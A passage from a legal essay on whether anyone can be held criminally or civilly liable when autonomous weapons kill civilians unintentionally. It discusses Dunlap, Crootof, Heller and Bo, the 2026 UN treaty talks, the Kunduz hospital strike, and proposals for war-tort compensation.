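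O'Connell's argument is harder for Dunlap to answer than that of *Mind the Gap*. His warning about lacunae hardly applies to her argument, because she does not say that the law has a gap, and a treaty of this sort would confirm a prohibition that she thinks already exists. Her point about prediction also starts from a standard close to his own, that a person who launches a weapon should be able to anticipate what it will do. Dunlap believes that testing can make this possible, at least for some weapons, while O'Connell believes that it cannot for learning systems. That is partly an engineering question, and the answer may differ between a weapon that hunts submarines in the open ocean and one that looks for gunmen in a city. No test result could answer her objection about dignity, and Dunlap's remarks on precision and fatigue are irrelevant to it.

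Human Rights Watch (2016) replied to its critics in *Making the Case*, published that December. It answered 16 of their contentions, drawing on diplomatic statements, public surveys and UN reports as well as law. The paper expanded one from May 2014 to cover issues that had come up since. Accountability is only one of the dangers it discusses. Human Rights Watch also doubts that the weapons could comply with humanitarian and human rights law, raises non-legal dangers, and argues that a ban is feasible. So even if Dunlap were entirely right that somebody will usually be answerable, most of those other objections would remain.

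### The treaty talks in late 2026

Governments have not settled whether existing law is enough. The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which 128 countries have ratified and which works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Before its review conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating rules for autonomous weapons. The Straits Times' *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons* (2026) reported as the meeting opened that both countries looked set to resist. They largely succeeded, as the conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to binding rules, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Magnus Løvold, who works for Lex International, an advocacy group that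 favours a treaty, writes in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol. He says Russia refused the word "negotiate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was dropped at about half past three on the last morning. The United States still regulates its own autonomous weapons through Directive 3000.09.

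One of the arguments in Geneva closely resembled Dunlap's dispute with Human Rights Watch. Løvold reports that delegates debated whether a new instrument should mainly "clarify" or "codify" existing law, with new rules only "where necessary". In 2018 Dunlap predicted that the major military powers would not join a significant agreement in the near future, and so far he has been right. He also hoped that the discussions would begin to produce norms for testing. Eight years later they have produced no binding ones, and the governments that would have to agree on them could not agree to negotiate.

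## Whether anyone is liable when no one intended the harm

Nobody in this dispute denies that a commander who deliberately sends an autonomous weapon against civilians is guilty of a war crime. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, calls that an easy case, along with that of a commander who recklessly uses such a weapon in a city where it cannot tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. The hard case arises when no person acts intentionally or recklessly, but the weapon still does something that looks like a war crime, such as torpedoing a cruise ship.

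In an invented example, an army tests an autonomous weapon that searches for military lorries. In desert trials it mistakes 1 in 200 civilian lorries for military ones, and the commander who will use it knows this error rate. Later the weapon destroys a civilian lorry and kills the driver. This could happen in the same desert, in a town where nobody has tested the weapon, or in the desert after a software update that nobody told the commander about. In each case the commander wanted to destroy only military lorries.

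Dunlap's standard for activation gives fairly clear answers. The town commander fails it because there was no good reason to expect the weapon to behave among delivery vans as it did on open sand. The commander in the update case passes, unless there was reason to suspect a change. The desert commander probably passes too, depending on the traffic. If ten civilian lorries are likely to come within the weapon's reach, and its mistakes are independent, it has about a 5% chance of attacking at least one of them. The chance is about 50% with 140 lorries and over 99% with 1,000.

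The trial result may also be less reliable than it looks. If the testers showed the weapon only 200 civilian lorries and it misidentified one, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 36. A commander who reasonably understands the weapon ought to know how many lorries the testers used.

Failing Dunlap's standard is not a crime in itself, however. A prosecutor would have to rely on command responsibility or direct responsibility.

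### Can a machine be a subordinate?

Command responsibility requires a subordinate who commits a crime, and most lawyers think a machine cannot be such a subordinate. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020) argue in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* that it can. They write about software that attacks computer networks, and their example is Stuxnet, the worm that wrecked centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant. Its operators could not contact it once it was inside. The same reasoning would apply equally well to a weapon that attacks lorries.

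Buchan and Tsagourias note that a commander gives the weapon orders, supervises it, and can replace or withdraw it, much as with soldiers, who also make their own decisions. They accept that this control may be too weak if the weapon acts too fast or out of contact. Nobody can punish a machine, but the Rome Statute also refers to repressing crimes, and they think a commander can do that by having the fault repaired or taking the weapon out of service.

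The underlying crime is harder to establish. Dunlap considers whether a machine could have the required mental element, since the Rome Statute defines knowledge as awareness and a machine is in some sense aware of what its sensors detect. But he prefers to read "crime" here as only the prohibited act, whatever the state of mind behind it. He points out that a commander who lets a mentally impaired soldier kill civilians is liable even if the soldier has an excuse.

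This would extend the doctrine well beyond machines. A soldier who shells an ambulance, honestly believing it is a tank, has also done the prohibited act without the mental element. If the act alone is enough, commanders would be liable for their soldiers' honest mistakes whenever they should have foreseen them. Heller, in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), reports that nearly all scholars, for and against the weapons, reject the idea of a machine subordinate. Crootof seems right to object that such a rule would really punish commanders for deploying a weapon negligently, under the name of an older doctrine.

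If a court accepted the idea anyway, the town commander would be at serious risk of conviction, because Buchan and Tsagourias say that reasonable commanders do not deploy a weapon in an environment where they have not tested it. The desert commander would be at some risk, since the two writers treat a misidentification during training as a warning of future crimes. Conviction in that case would depend on whether the commander had taken reasonable precautions, such as keeping the weapon away from busy roads. The commander in the update case would probably escape conviction, unless that commander had agreed in advance to automatic updates without limiting what they could change.

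If the court rejected the idea, command responsibility would apply only where a human subordinate had committed a crime, for example if a junior officer had launched the weapon in the town, knowing the danger, while the commander looked on.

### Recklessness, negligence and the reasonable commander

Direct responsibility depends on what the commander was thinking at launch. The Red Cross commentary on Additional Protocol I, which Crootof quotes, describes a reckless person as one who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". Read literally, that covers the desert commander, who knew the weapon might hit the wrong lorry, but also nearly everyone who has fired artillery. A workable rule has to depend on how large the risk was and whether there was a good enough reason to take it.

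Jens David Ohlin predicted in *The Combatant's Stance* (2016) that many cases about autonomous weapons would depend on the commander's recklessness. Dunlap quotes Ohlin as saying that international criminal law has struggled to develop a coherent way of prosecuting it. Crootof notes that Ohlin also worried that the law may treat a reckless commander as no less guilty than one who meant to kill. Ohlin suggested grading the offences.

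Whether a reckless commander is liable depends heavily on which court hears the case. The International Criminal Court does not generally accept recklessness as grounds for liability, and Buchan and Tsagourias note that its judges have required virtual certainty that the harm would follow. A desert commander who ran a 5% risk would go free there. A commander who released the weapon where 1,000 civilian lorries were due to pass would have a weaker defence, but could still argue that nobody had aimed at civilians.

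The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as grounds for conviction, so it could have convicted the town commander for going ahead after realising that the desert figure might not hold. If the commander never considered that possibility, that is negligence. Under the Red Cross commentary, ordinary negligence is not a war crime, but failing to seek precise information deserves at least disciplinary punishment. A commander who never asked for the test reports fits that description well.

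Dunlap replied to Ohlin in 2018. He did not dispute Ohlin's reading of the precedents, but suggested that people who act unreasonably with autonomous weapons could also be held accountable. He relied on the "reasonable military commander" test and the similar test in the Galić judgment. He wrote that an attacker whose unreasonable use of the weapon causes excessive civilian casualties "may be criminally culpable", and that this might "mitigate if not obviate" Ohlin's concerns.

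The reply does not distinguish a breach of the rules from a crime. The reasonable commander standard tests whether an attack broke the rule of proportionality. For a grave breach, the protocol also requires that the attacker acted wilfully, and a commander can be thoroughly unreasonable without acting wilfully. In another passage from Galić that Dunlap cites, the judges said that a court may sometimes infer from an apparently disproportionate attack that the attacker was aiming at civilians. Unreasonableness can therefore be evidence of intent, but one dead lorry driver is weak evidence. The evidence would be stronger if the town commander kept launching the weapon after several lorries had burned.

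The test also doesn't fit the lorry case well, because proportionality concerns civilians harmed by an attack on something else, and this weapon attacked the lorry itself. Dunlap gives good reasons to think that the town commander broke the rules, but not that the commander is a war criminal.

States could decide that negligence is enough for criminal liability. Crootof acknowledges that there are precedents. In 1921 a German court convicted a captain of causing death through culpable negligence, because he had passed on what he wrongly believed was an order to kill enemy wounded. Azerbaijan and the Netherlands allow prosecutions for war crimes committed negligently. Crootof still opposes the idea, arguing that lethal accidents are so common in war that "every commander would be a war criminal", and that prosecutions would look political. She also doubts that the rule could stay confined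 to autonomous weapons, since a court would have to explain why carelessness with one weapon is a crime when equally disastrous carelessness with another is not. Her objection about commanders is overstated, because a court could require gross negligence. Her objection about confining the rule is stronger, although someone who wanted more prosecutions might be willing to extend it to every weapon.

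Dunlap would have had a stronger argument if he had relied on national military law. Crootof mentions in footnotes that American military law already punishes culpably negligent acts that cause an unlawful death, and that a military appeals court in 1979 saw a "special need" in the armed forces to make even simple negligence a crime when it kills. In principle, a court-martial could try the town commander on that basis without calling the offence a war crime, but it is less certain that anyone would bring such a charge over a decision made in combat.

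### What a commander can foresee

With fixed software and familiar ground, a commander can foresee roughly how often the weapon will go wrong, though not which lorry it will hit. That is enough to make a judgement. If the system learns, the commander may not be able to foresee even how often it will go wrong.

Bo, in *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), expects guilt in cases involving autonomous weapon systems (AWS) like these to depend on whether the risk of unintended harm was foreseeable and understandable. She points out that an accuracy rate comes from a sample of data and may not hold in new circumstances, which is exactly the town commander's problem. Many states recognise that it is still difficult to train a system to identify people who are wounded or surrendering. There is also no agreement on how much error is too much. Bo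 asks whether an error rate of 50% or 70% would make a weapon indiscriminate, and finds no clear answer.

If a weapon keeps learning in the field, the update case becomes the normal one, because the weapon that attacks the lorry differs somewhat from the one that was tested. An army can avoid this by freezing the software before testing and retesting after every change, but it then loses some of the benefit of a weapon that learns.

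Crootof rejects the argument that commanders who use learning systems have had fair warning because everyone knows such systems are unpredictable. Commanders also know that any soldier might commit a crime, and the law has never treated that general knowledge as notice of a particular crime. Heller is stricter about a weapon that has already gone wrong, and says an operator who went on using it "could hardly plead ignorance". These positions are compatible. But the comparison with soldiers is slightly too favorable to the commander, because armies have centuries of experience with soldiers and may have none with a particular system in a particular town.

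Someone else may have foreseen harm that the commander could not. Heller imagines a weapon that confuses police uniforms with military ones and kills a group of policemen. The officer who activated it didn't know about the flaw, but the programmer who tested it did, and Heller would convict the programmer of aiding and abetting. The same charge might apply to an engineer who knew that the update made the weapon worse at recognising civilian lorries and released it anyway. The charge is slightly odd, since an accomplice normally needs a crime to assist and the officer has not committed one. An engineer who forgot to send out the notice has only been negligent.

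Critics also worry that so many people work on these weapons that each can blame the others. Heller responds by citing the Yugoslav tribunal's case against Naser Orić, in which the judges held that prosecutors of a superior don't have to name the person who committed the crime, only show that the person belonged to a group under the superior's control. The ruling helps only if someone on the software team is guilty, even if nobody can tell who.

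### Whether human error leaves the same gap

Heller accepts that autonomous weapons will sometimes kill people unlawfully without anyone being guilty, but points out that the same is already true of soldiers. For example, wind may carry bombs from a military base into a civilian area, or a soldier may shoot a child after mistaking a stuffed toy for a grenade. An honest mistake rules out intent, knowledge and recklessness, even if it was grossly negligent. Heller concludes that this lack of liability counts against autonomous weapons only if they make such errors more often than people do. He expects them eventually to make fewer, since they do not get tired or frightened.

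On 3 October 2015, an American gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, run by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières. The attack is a good test of whether anyone is liable for unintended harm, because people chose the target. According to Drake's *Evaluating Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), the AC-130 took off early, without its list of protected buildings, to attack a Taliban compound. Its video feed failed, missile fire forced it off course, and the coordinates it had been given then led to an empty field. The crew looked for a building that resembled the target and mistook the hospital for it. Senior officers confirmed the new coordinates without the required check against their own list, and troops on the ground confirmed them without seeing the building. The gunship fired for 29 minutes and killed 42 people, although the air base at Bagram learned after about 12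 minutes that the building was a hospital.

The military's investigators called the attack unintentional and found no war crime. They blamed a chain of human errors and failures of equipment and procedure that they could not attribute to any one person. Sixteen people received administrative punishments, and nobody went on trial.

Drake classes the gunship as a semi-autonomous weapon, but its autonomy had little to do with the result, so Kunduz supports Heller on the criminal law. Unlike in the desert case, though, investigators at Kunduz could point to people who had skipped a required check. The desert commander and the testers skipped nothing, so there might be nobody even to discipline. The town and update cases look more like Kunduz, because someone should have run a test or sent a message.

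Bo replied to Heller in a 2025 article. She agrees that the law already lets many mistakes go unpunished, but does not accept that this is inevitable. She suggests that calling something a "mistake" can hide systemic failures. She also rejects the comparison between people and machines, because armies mostly plan to use them together. Her main example is Lavender, software that the Israeli army has used to mark people as targets. A source told the magazine +972 that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, mostly to check that the target was male. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, since a person gives the final approval. But if that officer approves the wrong man, it is hard to say whether the error was human or mechanical.

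Bo adds that armies do not publish proper figures on how often people choose the wrong target, so nobody can answer Heller's question about who errs more. This criticism is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who claims that machines are worse. The frequency of errors is also not all that matters, because a fault in the lorry weapon's software is present in every copy the army owns, whereas a frightened soldier's mistake is usually his alone.

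Heller describes the current law better than Bo, who is more interested in changing it. Bo expects prosecutors to turn from people who launch attacks to people who fail to supervise them, though she had found no prosecutions over AI-enabled targeting when she wrote. She also warns against blaming whoever is nearest. Studies of aviation found that investigators kept holding pilots responsible as automated systems took over more of the flying. The commander in the update case could easily be blamed in the same way.

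### Remedies outside criminal law

The response to Kunduz is an example of what Dickinson (2018), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, calls administrative accountability, meaning the inquiries, non-criminal penalties and reforms that an army or a government department can order after a suspected violation. These measures do not require proof of criminal intent, and they can change an organisation as well as punish individuals. An inquiry into the update case could reprimand the engineer and, unlike a criminal court, could also stop anyone installing new software without the commander's signature. Dickinson concedes that all of this depends on officials being willing to act, but she hopes that permanent procedures will create a body of experts inside government who take the law seriously.

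James Kraska, who teaches law at the US Naval War College, holds that there is no accountability gap because commanders have military accountability. Armed forces expect commanders to answer to their superiors for what happens under their command, and a commander can lose the post over something that no court would call a crime. In that sense, somebody is accountable for all three lorries. But Human Rights Watch wants accountability to include a finding of wrongdoing that victims can see, and quietly removing a commander does not provide one. Removal might also be unfair in the desert case.

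Crootof would make states pay for "war torts", which are serious violations of the law of war, whether or not any individual is guilty. (A tort is a civil wrong, such as a car accident caused by careless driving.) For autonomous weapons she proposes strict liability, which means that the victim need not prove that anyone was careless. She argues that carelessness would be nearly impossible to prove with weapons this complex. Strict liability would also encourage states to think about how often they use the weapons, whereas under a negligence rule a state that took proper care would owe nothing, however often its weapons caused harm.

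The definition of a war tort may not cover the harm to the driver's family, because if the desert commander took every reasonable precaution, the attack may not have violated the law of war. Crootof quotes the law professor Michael Reisman, who thinks states should compensate civilians whether or not an attack was lawful. That rule would cover the desert lorry, but it would also cover much of ordinary warfare, so states would presumably resist it.

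Crootof thinks states object less to paying compensation than to admitting guilt. After the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, the United States offered the families compensation within days, and in 1996 it agreed to pay $61.8 million to settle Iran's case at the International Court of Justice, but it never admitted fault. That court can hear a case only if the states involved consent, and in 2016 only 72 of the UN's 193 members had given general consent to its jurisdiction. The United States, Russia and China had not. Crootof suggests a special tribunal, with independent officials who could sue on behalf of victims too poor or too far away to sue themselves. States would have to agree to create it, and those that use autonomous weapons most would have the most to pay.
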